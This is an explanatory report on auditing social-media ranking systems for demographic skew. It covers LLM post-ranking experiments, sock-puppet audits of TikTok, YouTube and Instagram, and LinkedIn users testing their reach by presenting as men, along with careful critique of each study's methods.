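| Information | Text only; text with account figures such as followers; text with the post's likes and retweets; all of these; all of these plus the nine survey traits |

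Each of the 90 conditions used the same 100 batches of posts, giving 9,000 rankings. A difference between two conditions therefore can't come from one having better posts.

The five levels of information separate three ways a ranking can become unequal. A model may prefer content that some groups write more of. It may rely on engagement figures, which reflect who got attention in the past. Or it may respond directly to the author's identity, if someone discloses it.

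### How a taste for news becomes an age gap

All three models selected similar kinds of posts when given only the text. Under the neutral instruction, posts about news and social concerns were 27.6 percentage points more common among the chosen posts than among the rejected ones. The chosen posts were also longer, more negative and more opinionated, and they mentioned other users less often. A post's topic explained 4.4% of the variation in the models' selections, while the author's ideology, the strongest of the nine survey traits, explained 0.4%.

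Selecting posts by topic alone can produce a demographic skew, even though those percentages are small. News posts were 34.7% of the pool, so a gap of 27.6 points means that the models picked about 17% of news posts and 6% of all others. News made up 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over and 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24, so a model that selected only by topic would pick about 12% of the oldest group's posts and 8% of the youngest group's. If every author contributed about the same number of posts, the oldest group's share of the chosen posts would then exceed its share of the rejected posts by about 3 points. This is close to the measured 3.5 points, but the match is rough because the measured figure averages all six instructions, and the models probably favored news less under some of them.

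### Which differences survive the content controls

To find out how much of each skew the measured content accounts for, the team needed a method suited to picks from a fixed batch. The ten picks are not independent, since every post a model chooses leaves one place fewer for the rest. A conditional logit deals with this by comparing posts only with their rivals in the same batch. It gives each post a score, which is the sum of its features $x_i$ multiplied by weights $\beta$, and it assumes that a model is more likely to choose a set of posts with a higher total score:

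$$P(\text{chosen set }K)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{i\in K}x_i^{\top}\beta\right)}{\sum_{S}\exp\left(\sum_{i\in S}x_i^{\top}\beta\right)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every set $S$ of ten posts that the language model could have chosen from the 100, about 17 trillion sets. The team looked for the weights that make the actual choices most likely. A positive weight on "male" means that the language model chose posts by men over competing posts by women more often than chance would predict. The team then added topic, length, tone and style as features, so the weight on "male" reflected only what those features could not explain. For Claude, the weight fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

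The median fall in the significant weights, 32.8%, hides a good deal of variation:

| Group | Skew with text only (points) | After content controls |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 | Significant for all three models |
| Aged 25–34 | −2.7 | Significant for all three |
| Left | +3.8 | Significant for all three |
| Centre | −4.9 | Significant for two |
| Centre-right | −2.4 | Significant for all three |
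| Right | +2.6 | Significant for none |
| Men | Favoured by Claude and Gemini, slightly disfavoured by GPT-4o Mini | Smaller, but significant for all three |
| Black authors | −1.6 to −2.7, depending on the model | Significant for Claude only |
| Income of $100,000 or more | +3.7 (median) | Gemini's preference disappeared |
| High-school education only | −3.2 (median) | Significant for Claude and Gemini |

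Percentage points make the losses of small groups look minor. Black authors were 8.6% of the sample, so if posts were spread evenly across authors, they got 17% to 28% fewer places than a proportional selection would have given them. Authors aged 25 to 34 got about 15% fewer.

The evidence on income and education is weaker. The models disagreed, and some differences, including the largest, disappeared once the team controlled for content. One of these was a preference for authors who had not finished high school, a group of only 12 people.

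The counts of significant results are probably somewhat too high as well, because the formula treats each ranking as independent evidence. In fact, each author wrote about ten of the posts, and the same batches were used with every instruction.

The differences that remain after the controls might arise because the model recognises who is writing. Pagan and colleagues tested this by asking the models to guess each author's traits from a post. Claude got race right 79% of the time, the same score as always answering "white", and identified only 17% of Black authors correctly. On gender it scored 69%, against 54% for always giving the most common answer. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly declined to guess. So there is little sign that the models can name an author's group. They could still respond to vocabulary or dialect that is more common in one group, which a guessing test would not detect.

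### Engagement figures and disclosed identity

The models used likes and retweets when they could see them. Likes explained 0.3% of the variation in their choices when hidden and 2.3% when visible. Showing follower counts had much less effect. But large accounts collect more likes, so a model that saw likes but not follower counts still favoured large accounts. The chosen authors had a mean of about 57,000 followers when the models saw text alone and about 116,000 when they also saw likes and retweets. The median author in the sample had 133 followers, so a few very large accounts could explain both averages.

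Most of the skews widened as the models got more information. Between the text-only level and the level with all the information, the median advantage of left-leaning authors rose from 4.0 to 8.2 points and that of the highest earners from 3.7 to 6.8. Republicans went from slightly over-represented to under-represented by 2.5 points. The shortfall for Black authors barely changed. The oldest authors lost part of their advantage when engagement figures were added, so engagement figures don't always favour groups that already had an advantage.

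Most of this change came from the engagement and account figures, and disclosing the survey traits as well added little. The team disclosed the traits only to models that already had the engagement figures, so the experiment doesn't show how disclosure would affect a model that had only the text. The team also presented the traits as a list under each post, and a model might react differently to a name or a profile picture.

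### What the instruction changes

The wording of the task mattered more than disclosing identity. With text alone, the average skew across the nine traits was 1.0 to 1.4 points when the team asked for engaging, popular or generally interesting posts, and 3.1 points when it asked for controversial ones. The age skew changed direction, from −1.7 points under "popular" to +11.5 under "controversial". Men also gained 11.5 points under "controversial", which would take them from 46% of the authors to about 56% of the chosen posts. GPT-4o Mini favoured women by 7 points when asked for engaging posts, and men by about as much when asked for controversial ones.

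Under the "engaging" instruction, only 29% of the eventual skew came from the text, while 58% came from the engagement and account figures. Under "controversial", the proportions were 72% and 15%. Once the models had all the information, the average skews under the six instructions were much closer together, between 2.4 and 3.7 points. An auditor who tested "engaging" on text alone would therefore miss most of the skew and could conclude that the instruction is nearly fair. This matters because platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement. Even the test with all the information may understate the effect, since more than half of the posts in the sample had no likes.

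### Why inferred traits make the test circular

The same team's earlier audit, *Polarization by Default*, had no survey data. It used the same six instructions and gave the models only the text of posts from Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit. The models produced 5,400 rankings, picking 54,000 posts from the 540,000 they were shown; the paper counts all 540,000 as selections. They most strongly preferred polarised posts. This preference appeared on all three platforms and was especially strong when the models were told only to rank the posts, so leaving out the objective does not make a model neutral.

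For the Twitter posts, the team also tested which groups of authors the ranking models favoured. Two small language models guessed the gender, politics and minority status of 279 authors from their profiles and posts, and the team kept a label only when both agreed. Minority status was unknown in 48.4% of cases. By these labels, left-leaning authors were over-represented by 9.0 points and right-leaning authors under-represented by 4.2 points.

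The audit labeled authors using the same text that the models ranked, which can produce misleading results. Suppose one language model labels an author left-wing because of certain phrases, and another selects the author's posts because of the same phrases. The audit will then find that left-wing authors do well, even if their real politics had no effect on selection. Similarly, people who seldom write about politics are labeled "unknown", and the models under-selected authors with that label by 5.0 points. This apparent demographic gap may only reflect the models' preference for posts about news and politics.

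Survey answers avoid this circularity because they don't depend on what a person tweets. With self-reported ideology, the advantage of left-leaning authors was 3.8 points, or about 3.4 when measured against the whole pool, as in the earlier audit. Right-leaning authors were over-represented too. It isn't possible to say how much of the change comes from the better labels, because the two audits also had different authors and posts, and the later one used a newer version of Gemini. Both audits found that the advantage depended on the instructions given to the model. In the earlier audit, the advantage of left-leaning authors was 16.7 points under "controversial" and almost nothing under "popular".

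### The distance from a live feed

In both audits, the models selected posts without tailoring them to a particular viewer. Live feeds are personalised, which could shrink or widen these skews. The selections also didn't gain anyone followers, whereas on a platform a small advantage can feed back into the next round of rankings, as the network simulations show.

The laboratory models bear a particularly loose resemblance to X's main ranker, which predicts one viewer's behaviour and scores each post separately. The laboratory models read 100 posts at once and followed a written instruction, and none of them was Grok. Attie is a closer match because its users describe the feed they want and Claude builds it, although their descriptions would replace the six instructions.

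The sample further limits the results. Of the 1,000 authors, 44% were 55 or older and 78.7% were white. Only 17 were Asian and 16 were under 25. The nine traits did not include language or region, two of the divisions that matter most outside rich English-speaking countries. The makers of all three models have since replaced them. Gemini went from slightly favouring women to favouring men between the two audits, so a new model may not favour the same groups as the old one.

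The sizes and directions of these skews therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for X or any other platform. The finding most likely to apply to real platforms is that a ranking system can produce demographic skew without any information about who wrote the posts. It held for models from three companies, and the test is inexpensive to repeat on a new model. To test a particular platform, an auditor would need the prompt that the platform gives its model, because a change of wording could triple the average text-only skew in the laboratory. Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok's prompts were among the parts missing from X's published code.

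## Simulated users on live platforms

An auditor who can't obtain a platform's prompts or model weights can still open accounts on the live service, make them behave in a fixed way and record what the platform recommends. Researchers call these automated accounts sock puppets. They receive the platform's real recommendations, adjusted to each account's history, which a laboratory ranking can't reproduce. The auditor also doesn't have to guess who a user is, because the auditor decides what each account looks like. But an account's clicks are the platform's main source of information about it, so it is hard to give an account a gender without also giving it a set of interests.

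Sock puppets measure what different groups see as readers. Testing how far a group's own posts travel takes accounts with real followers.

### Building and training the accounts

The auditor varies one trait and tries to hold everything else constant. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) varied age on TikTok to test whether the platform was targeting minors with commercial videos. They paired accounts whose birth dates gave an age of 16 or 17 with accounts whose birth dates gave an age of 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and interest, and a German internet address. They ran at the same time for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. If they had run at different times, a news event or software update between the runs could have looked like an effect of age.

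A new account has no history, so the auditor has to train it. Solarova and colleagues' beauty accounts, for example, searched for terms such as "makeup" and "skincare". A language model used each video's title and description to classify whether it matched the interest, and the account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. Training stopped once the account had watched 25 matching videos or checked 51 candidates. For the next ten days, the accounts applied the same rule to their feeds, and the software recorded every video, including the ones they skipped.

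An auditor can also work without logging in, because YouTube tracks browsers with cookies. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), a study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, gave each sock puppet a fresh browser, used only once so that no history carried over. The browsers ran on computers physically in the country. Earlier audits had found that stating an age in a Google account made no significant difference to YouTube's recommendations, so Escher and colleagues signalled age only through the videos each puppet watched.

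Two simulated users with identical instructions still get different feeds, because recommendations are partly random and every click affects the next batch. Solarova and colleagues dropped politics as a topic after that pair's feeds drifted into AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistani politics, which neither the software nor the human checkers could label reliably. That left 7,095 videos but only three pairs, each with one adult and one minor account. Commercial content made up about 23% of what each adult account saw. For minors it was 5% with the fitness interest, 6% with gaming and 26% with beauty. With one pair per interest, nobody can tell whether beauty is a real exception or those two feeds happened to develop differently, and more videos from the same six accounts would not settle it. Solarova and colleagues also warn that audits of this kind are hard to reproduce and go out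 of date quickly.

### Political videos on YouTube

*Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used far more accounts, 80 "male-coded" and 80 "female-coded". Each account first watched ten videos, eight from categories popular with its assigned gender and two from News & Politics. It then followed YouTube's recommendations for 150 steps. At each step, the software recorded the recommended videos and clicked on one, choosing the gendered categories 80% of the time and news 20%. It varied the pauses between clicks, as a person would.

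The accounts collected 509,336 recommendations, of which 78,728 were political. The main comparison covers the last 50 steps, when the feeds had had time to settle:

| Last 50 steps | Female-coded | Male-coded | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political videos, as a share of all recommendations | 17.2% | 13.4% | 0.009 |
| *As a share of political videos:* | | | |
| Law and crime | 9.4% | 17.8% | 0.000005 |
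| Defence | 17.3% | 24.5% | 0.04 |
| International affairs | 15.1% | 11.4% | 0.009 |
| Culture and arts | 8.1% | 4.9% | 0.003 |
| Environment | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.002 |
| Ideologically neutral | 70.9% | 63.3% | 0.02 |
| Left-leaning | 18.0% | 22.9% | 0.07 |
| Right-leaning | 12.5% | 11.5% | 0.50 |

Accounts of the same kind varied a lot. The standard deviation of the political share was 10.1 points among female-coded accounts and 7.8 among male-coded ones, so the uncertainty in the gap between the two averages is

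$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{10.1^2}{80}+\frac{7.8^2}{80}}\approx 1.4\text{ points}$$

The 3.8-point gap in political content between female-coded and male-coded accounts has a 95% interval of about 1 to 6.6 points. With five accounts of each kind, the margin would have been about 13 points either way. With one of each, the male-coded account would have seen more politics than the female-coded one nearly four times in ten, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions.

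Tan and colleagues compared male-coded and female-coded accounts on 21 issues. Eight differed at the usual 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. Only law and crime remains clearly significant after a strict correction for so many tests. The percentages are also shares of political videos, and male-coded accounts saw less politics overall. Defence made up a larger share of their political videos, but multiplying the averages puts it at about 3% of the whole feed for both kinds of account. Law and crime still differs, at roughly 2.4% of the feed for male-coded accounts and 1.6% for female-coded ones.

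The female-coded accounts saw more videos labeled ideologically neutral, and the male-coded accounts saw somewhat more labeled left-leaning, though the second difference could be due to chance. A language model, GPT-5 mini, assigned the labels mostly from video titles. Its labels matched those of human coders in 93% of cases in a 10% sample, but a title may not reveal a video's slant.

Male-coded accounts also had more political videos in common than female-coded accounts did. Among male-coded accounts, 29% of pairs had received more than 20 of the same political videos, compared with 20% of pairs among female-coded accounts. When the team reshuffled the gender labels 1,000 times, differences that large were rare (p = 0.003).

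### Gender or interests

The male-coded accounts watched videos about cars, sports and gaming, and the female-coded accounts watched how-to and style videos and a category called People & Blogs. Tan and colleagues took these associations from earlier research on YouTube's audiences and otherwise set up the accounts identically. They write that "male" and "female" refer to viewing patterns, not identities. The experiment therefore shows that someone who watches cars, sports and gaming gets somewhat different political content from someone who watches style tutorials and personal vlogs. A woman who watches football would presumably get the "male" feed. A recommender that doesn't use gender could easily produce the difference in political content, for instance if the audience for vlogs overlaps more with the audience for news.

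In the study, male-coded accounts saw a wider spread of video categories than female-coded accounts, with an entropy (a measure of how evenly a feed is spread) of 2.79 against 2.68. This difference may be partly an artefact of the coding, because the male-coded accounts followed three categories and the female-coded accounts only two. About half of each feed came from the followed categories, and splitting that half evenly across three categories instead of two could raise the entropy by more than the observed difference.

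The design is still relevant to gender if men and women watch different things, because interests can then act as a proxy. But the audit measures the effect of a pure viewing profile, and real people's viewing is more mixed. If 60% of women and 40% of men had the female-coded profile and everyone else had the male-coded one, the gap in political videos between women and men would be a fifth of the 3.8-point gap between the profiles, or about 0.8 points. To find the real gap, the auditor would need data on what men and women actually watch, which sock puppets can't supply.

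An auditor could copy Solarova and colleagues' design and give paired accounts different declared genders but identical viewing. If declared gender has as little effect on YouTube as declared age apparently did, any gender disparity arises mostly through viewing habits. The auditor could also compare accounts that watch only car videos with accounts that watch only gaming videos. If these two "male" groups differed as much as the male-coded and female-coded accounts did, there would be little reason to describe the original gap as a gender gap.

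Tan and colleagues add a simple model of how such differences might grow. Each simulated user $i$ has a gender label $g_i$ and a mix of 21 political issues, $x_i$, which starts out random. The system scores how similar two users are and draws recommendations mostly from similar ones:

$$S_{ij}=\cos(x_i,x_j)+\beta\,\delta(g_i,g_j),\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{S_{ik}/\tau}}$$

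Here $\delta$ is 1 if the users share a label and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is a bonus for sharing it, and $\tau$ sets how much randomness the system allows. $P_{ij}$ is the probability that user $i$ gets a recommendation based on user $j$'s mix. Issues that are already prominent in a user's own mix grow fastest. When $\tau$ is low, even a small bonus can have a large effect. With $\beta=0.05$ and $\tau=0.02$, the system is about 12 times as likely to base a recommendation on a user with the same label as on an equally similar user with the other label. Over 150 steps, the two groups' issues diverge.

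The model assumes a same-gender bonus, though, so it isn't evidence that YouTube has one. The real accounts differed in the categories they watched, and a bonus for shared categories would work the same way. Because the model doesn't link any issue to either label, it can explain why two groups diverge but not why the male-coded accounts got law and crime. Tan and colleagues say that it doesn't identify YouTube's mechanism.

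### Kyrgyz and Russian on YouTube

A video's language is easier to vary cleanly than a viewer's gender because it is a property of the video itself. In Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic, Russian is still an official language and carries more prestige than Kyrgyz in much of city life. In earlier fieldwork with 15 families in the capital, Bishkek, members of Escher and colleagues' team had heard parents blame YouTube for their children's preference for Russian, and 70 of the 74 videos the researchers saw children watch were in Russian. The audit tested whether YouTube was steering children toward Russian videos. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos by hand because no available software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz.

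In the first experiment, 232 sock puppets opened YouTube's homepage in Bishkek and another 232 did so in the village of Kochkor. Native Russian speakers make up 23.2% of the population in Bishkek and 0.06% in Kochkor's region. The software recorded the top six videos on each homepage. In the second experiment, the team took 144 popular search terms from Google Trends, 59 typical of children and 85 of adults. It ran each term in three versions, as users had typed it, in Kyrgyz, and in Russian, for a total of 432 searches, and kept the top ten results from each.

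Escher and colleagues report odds ratios. A group with a share $p$ of recommendations has odds of $p/(1-p)$, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A value of 1 means no difference. If Kyrgyz videos were 30% of a page, an odds ratio of 1.15 in favour of Russian would mean Russian videos were 33%.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Russian against Kyrgyz videos, Bishkek homepage | 0.998 | 0.86–1.15 |
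| Russian against Kyrgyz videos, Kochkor homepage | 1.15 | 1.00–1.32 |
| Russian videos, Kochkor against Bishkek | 1.10 | 0.95–1.23 |
| Kyrgyz videos, Kochkor against Bishkek | 0.95 | 0.82–1.10 |
| Russian results, children's against adults' searches | 1.51 | 1.37–1.68 |
| English results, children's against adults' searches | 1.27 | 1.04–1.54 |
| Kyrgyz results, children's against adults' searches | 0.12 | 0.07–0.20 |
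| Russian against Kyrgyz results, words spelled alike in both | 4.81 | 3.53–6.56 |

Location made no detectable difference. A new user in a village where hardly anyone speaks Russian at home got about the same page as one in the capital. YouTube may not have been able to tell the two places apart, since an internet address often gives only a rough location. The simulated users' browsers were also set to prefer Kyrgyz, and a phone set to Russian might well get a page with less Kyrgyz.

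The search results differ much more. Children's search terms are more often in Russian (71%, against 31% of adults' terms), but the gap in results remained when the team balanced the number of Russian and Kyrgyz searches. The odds ratio of 0.12 for Kyrgyz results is a very large effect. Its wide interval suggests that it is based on few Kyrgyz videos, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

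YouTube returns so many Russian videos partly because some search terms are spelled alike in Kyrgyz and Russian. Many are names from international pop culture that children search for, such as Minecraft, Harry Potter and TikTok. These names don't indicate which language the child wants, and the results are mostly in Russian. People also often type Kyrgyz words with Russian letters because standard keyboards lack the Kyrgyz ones, which probably makes more searches ambiguous. When the search term was unmistakably Kyrgyz, Kyrgyz videos outnumbered those in any other language. Parents can therefore get more Kyrgyz results by translating a child's search into Kyrgyz.

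The language of a video also affects whom children see on screen. Student labellers saw people they perceived as ethnically Kyrgyz in only 2.7% of 4,424 Russian-language videos. Of the 1,378 videos featuring ethnically Kyrgyz people, 90% were in Kyrgyz. Fewer recommendations in Kyrgyz therefore mean less visibility for Kyrgyz creators, although the audit measured what viewers were shown, not creators' reach.

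### Browsing, and borrowing a parent's phone

In the browsing experiment, each puppet watched ten videos that signalled its persona, either a child or an adult who watched in Kyrgyz or Russian. It then took eight random steps, following a recommendation or returning to the homepage, and the software recorded the top six recommendations at each step. The team ran each persona 41 to 47 times.

Adult personas that had watched Kyrgyz videos kept getting mostly Kyrgyz videos, and child personas that had watched Russian videos kept getting Russian ones. For the child persona that had watched Kyrgyz videos, however, Kyrgyz led only at first. By the eighth step, English videos (odds ratio 1.75) and wordless videos (1.60) had overtaken Kyrgyz ones. Escher and colleagues conclude that children browsing YouTube see more Russian than Kyrgyz even after they signal a clear preference for Kyrgyz, but the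 comparisons they report for this persona show English and wordless videos, not Russian ones, overtaking Kyrgyz. A plausible reason is that cartoons are easily shared across languages, so a system that looks for similar cartoons will soon recommend ones that aren't in Kyrgyz.

They also write that such a child gets fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a brand-new user. But they compare recommendations seen while browsing with those on a first visit to the homepage, and YouTube may choose recommendations differently in those two places regardless of who the user is.

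The families in the fieldwork often shared phones and televisions, so the team simulated this too. A puppet watched ten videos as an adult, paused for five minutes, watched ten more as a child and then browsed. The team ran each arrangement roughly 30 to 40 times. When the adult and child both watched in Kyrgyz, the child saw more Kyrgyz than Russian or English videos at all eight steps. Even a child who watched in Russian got more Kyrgyz recommendations on the device of an adult who watched in Kyrgyz than on their own device.

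On this evidence, Escher and colleagues suggest that families share devices instead of buying children their own phones. This recommendation is uncertain for two reasons. First, the shared device had a history of twenty videos, ten of them watched by an adult, and the team did not report a control in which a child alone watched twenty. For the Kyrgyz-speaking families, simply watching more Kyrgyz videos might have worked as well as sharing. Second, the proportion of Kyrgyz recommendations on the shared device may still have been falling, since its decline between the first and last step only just missed significance (p = 0.06).

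It is also unclear how much children would like the result. Among the 20 videos that came up most often on devices shared by Kyrgyz-watching adults and children, many were Kyrgyz-language films. Children do search for films, but a parent's history may partly be filling the child's feed with things the parent would watch.

### Whether a shortage of Kyrgyz videos explains the pattern

Escher and colleagues argue that YouTube has plenty of Kyrgyz children's videos to recommend, even though far more people make videos in Russian. Two channels, one run by the state and one by UNICEF, hold more than 1,300 hours of them, enough for an hour a day for over three and a half years. Other channels supplied 80% of the Kyrgyz children's videos that the audit collected. The researchers also argue that if recommendations simply followed supply, most would be in English, the most common language of uploads.

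The hours rule out a shortage of Kyrgyz videos on YouTube, but supply could still have an effect, because most of the candidate pool could be Russian. If 8% of the suitable children's videos in the pool were Kyrgyz and 15% of the recommendations were, Kyrgyz would be over-represented relative to supply but badly under-represented relative to the number of Kyrgyz speakers. The argument about English has a similar gap, because it uses worldwide uploads, while the pool for a viewer in Bishkek probably reflects what people in the region watch, and many of them watch in Russian.

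The adult puppets are better evidence against the supply explanation, since YouTube evidently can keep recommending Kyrgyz videos to someone who watches them. But Kyrgyz videos for adults may be more numerous or more popular than those for children. An auditor could test this by counting the suitable videos in each language for each search term, recording their views, and checking whether Kyrgyz videos rank below equally popular Russian ones.

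Escher and colleagues name the number and popularity of videos in each language as possible causes, but do not claim to have established which is responsible. They argue that a technical explanation would not justify the outcome. That is a reasonable position for parents who want their children to keep Kyrgyz, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If there are too few Kyrgyz videos, more need to be made. If the ranking favours Russian, YouTube needs to make a change, such as adding the language filter the team proposes.

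The pattern may also be specific to Kyrgyzstan. When the team tried the same audit in Algeria, expecting to find French, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran.

### Four profiles on Instagram

In November 2026, the charity ActionAid's Italian branch published a much smaller test in *Suggerito per te* (2026), a report on misogyny on social media. The team created two male and two female Instagram profiles and analysed 1,400 videos. According to De Juliis's *A un ragazzo bastano 9 minuti per trovare il primo video sessista* (2026), two profiles only scrolled. The other two, one male and one female, searched for a topic, watched and liked the first three videos, and then went back to Instagram's suggestions. Whenever a sexist video appeared, these two profiles watched it to the end and liked it too.

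The active male profile first searched for "football" and got its first "alpha male" video after 1 minute 25 seconds. Its first openly misogynistic video was the 122nd, after 9 minutes 45 seconds, by which time the profile had also searched for video games and finance. In the seventh session, 47 of 50 suggestions were "toxic", a broad label. AgoraVox Italia's *Le piattaforme social e l’odio contro le donne* says it covers content that promotes rigid gender roles, such as the alpha male or the good housewife. The article also reports 97 videos about cleaning and the home in the female profiles and 2 in the male ones.

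A test with one account can prove that something happens on a platform, which is enough to refute a claim that it is impossible. Instagram, for example, took less than ten minutes to suggest misogynistic videos to a profile that had searched only for football, games and finance.

The test can't show how often this happens. With one success in one attempt, the share of such profiles that end up in the same place could be as low as one in twenty, by the usual 5% standard. If ten out of ten had done so, the minimum would be about three in four. The ten minutes also don't represent an ordinary boy's experience, because the profile liked every sexist video. The profiles that only scrolled are the better test of ActionAid's headline claim that such content reaches even people who do not look for it.

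The comparison between genders is even weaker. A difference of 97 to 2 is far too large to be chance variation within a feed, but the searches followed themes that the team had coded as male or female, so the test has the same problem as Tan and colleagues' experiment. It also had only one active account for each gender. Both active profiles searched for dating, and 82% of the suggestions to the male one were toxic, but by then the two had different histories, and Instagram could have been responding to those.

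ActionAid's team checked again three days after the last search. The share of misogynistic videos in the male profile had risen from 46% to 57% without any new interaction, AgoraVox Italia reports. If each check covered about 50 videos, as the seventh session did, an 11-point change could be due to chance.

*Recommending Toxicity*, an earlier test on TikTok and YouTube Shorts, separated two kinds of user that the Italian test combined. On each platform, two accounts posing as boys looked for ordinary male interests such as sport and gyms, two looked for anti-feminist content, and a fifth looked for nothing in particular. The test had no accounts posing as girls, so it couldn't compare genders.

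Fixing most of the Italian test's weaknesses would not take long. At the pace of the first ten minutes, scrolling through 350 videos takes about half an hour. Running 20 new profiles of each gender, all making the same searches in the same order, would take about 20 hours in total.

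## Users who tested their own reach on LinkedIn

People with established accounts have real followers, which sock puppets lack, so they can try to test their own reach by changing how they present themselves and watching the impression counts LinkedIn shows them. In late 2025, dozens of women did this by presenting themselves as men. Many reported very large increases in impressions, and LinkedIn replied that gender plays no part in its ranking.

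### From falling reach to the gender switch

*What's Happening With LinkedIn's Algorithm?* (Clark, July 2025) reported that users were seeing less engagement and blamed LinkedIn's campaign against AI-generated posts. These early complaints did not mention gender. In August, LinkedIn's vice president of engineering, Tim Jurka, wrote that the company had recently added large language models to the systems that classify and distribute posts, according to Telford's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*.

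Cindy Gallop, an entrepreneur with more than 140,000 followers, told Telford that her impressions "fell off a cliff" that year. Over the summer, she and another entrepreneur, Jane Evans, asked two men to join them in publishing the same post at the same time. The women had about 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, according to Rosseinsky's *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*. Gallop's post reached about 800 people, or 0.6% of her followers. Both men got several thousand impressions, and one reached more people than he had followers.

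The result became the original evidence for a gender bias, but Evans writes in the petition *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn* that the experiment "wasn't designed to test gender". She and Gallop were investigating why their own reach had collapsed. The petition also lists non-native English speakers, creators outside the US, the unemployed and users under 35 among the groups it describes as disadvantaged.

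In November, Megan Cornish, who writes about mental health, reported that her views rose 399% in a week after she made her profile more masculine. Many women tried something similar. The results below come from *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Rosseinsky, Telford and Hinchliffe, 2025), Sifted's *What women ‘bro-coding’ their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe’s tech industry* (2025), and a report in Mathrubhumi by the news agency AFP.

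| User | What she changed | Period | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender setting, profile text, wording of posts | One week | Views +399% |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name | 24 hours, against the previous seven days | Impressions +818% |
| Nicole Ratcliffe | Gender setting, name, photo | 48 hours | Reach rose |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting; kept her name, pronouns and photo | Two weeks | Impressions +914% |
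| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | Not given | People reached +220% |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | About three months | Impressions more than doubled |
| Kamales Lardi | Gender setting | A few days | Impressions +421% |
| Jo Dalton | Pronouns | Not given | Reach +244% |
| Rachel Maron | Pronouns, then gender setting a week later | One reposted text | From under 150 impressions to 30,717 |
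| Cass Cooper | Presented herself as a white man, then as a Black man | As little as a day | Reach fell sharply, then further |

Cooper, who is Black, had suspected that the white women's results would not hold for everyone. Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments on LinkedIn and found both women and men whose visibility had not changed meaningfully. According to Sifted, some men who switched to "female" lost engagement, while others saw little or no change.

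### LinkedIn's reply

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, answered on the company's engineering blog on 20 November 2025. She wrote that its algorithms use hundreds of signals to decide the visibility of posts and profiles, including a member's position, industry, network and activity, but not age, race or gender. She added that LinkedIn's teams had tested some of the members' comparisons. Social Media Today quotes her as saying that engagement differed between posts, but that their distribution was "not influenced by gender, pronouns, or any other demographic information".

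Jain argued that a side-by-side snapshot of unequal reach "doesn't automatically imply unfair treatment or bias". More people were posting, so there was more competition for attention. LinkedIn told Telford that posting had grown by 15% in a year and comments by 24%.

The company does use demographic data for testing. Jain said LinkedIn checks that no group is "systematically ranked lower relative to another" and that women, for instance, don't see more irrelevant posts than men. This is consistent with the denial, though Social Media Today thought it odd to mention the two together, because comparing men's and women's results requires knowing users' gender. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which Jain co-wrote, notes that definitions of fairness are often incompatible. A feed could pass a test that compares posts with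 equal predicted engagement and fail one that compares impressions per author. Press accounts of Jain's reply don't include the definition LinkedIn used or the size of any differences it found.

LinkedIn published a good deal about its feed in 2026, but little of it bears on the dispute. RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts* quotes a March blog post in which the company says its new ranking model uses "never demographic attributes", and reports that the denial was still on LinkedIn's help pages in August. LinkedIn engineers also published two technical papers that break down test results by how active or well connected members are, but not by gender. Outside researchers have audited LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, and *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes a privacy-protected study that used feed records to compare industries. Neither project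 measured whether women's posts reach fewer people.

### How a ranker could favour men without a gender field

*Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2026), one of the two papers, covers the stage that finds posts from people a member isn't connected to. A version of Meta's language model Llama 3 converts text descriptions of members and posts into lists of numbers. LinkedIn trained it on past behaviour so that each member's list is close to those of posts they engaged with, and the system retrieves the posts with the closest lists.

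The description of a post contains its text, its popularity, and the author's name, headline, company, industry and job title, but no gender field. A first name usually indicates gender, though, so changing "Lucy" to "Luke" changes the model's input even though changing the gender setting does not. If members had engaged more with posts by men, the model could learn to favour male names, and LinkedIn's statement about the gender field would still be true. Ramanujam and colleagues do not report a test in which they swapped names. Any such effect would be limited to suggested posts, and they write that posts from members' own connections make up most of what people see.

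Past engagement could also make reach unequal. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the model that orders the feed. It predicts whether a member will like, comment on, share or spend time on a post, based on the post's popularity, the member's history with its author and up to 1,000 posts the member has already seen. The team removed about 80% of the older system's features but found that the model still needed popularity. Any reluctance among readers to engage with women's posts would therefore carry over into the model's predictions. Men are 57% of LinkedIn's users, according to Rosseinsky, and in the network simulations a majority's preference for its own members was enough to reduce a minority's visibility.

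Job title and industry can act as proxies too. Hinchliffe points out that a ranker relying on position and network will pass on whatever advantage men already have in business. LinkedIn has since added more of this kind of matching. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, November 2026) describes a model that compares posts from strangers with a generated summary of each member's profile, on factors including job title, industry, seniority and education.

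Finally, the ranker may place posts written in some styles above others. Carol Kulik, a management professor, told Telford that she didn't doubt LinkedIn's denial but that the algorithm would "of course" be sensitive to gendered language. Laboratory tests have found that language models can rank one group's posts above another's because of their content, though nobody has shown that LinkedIn's models rank posts in a masculine style higher.

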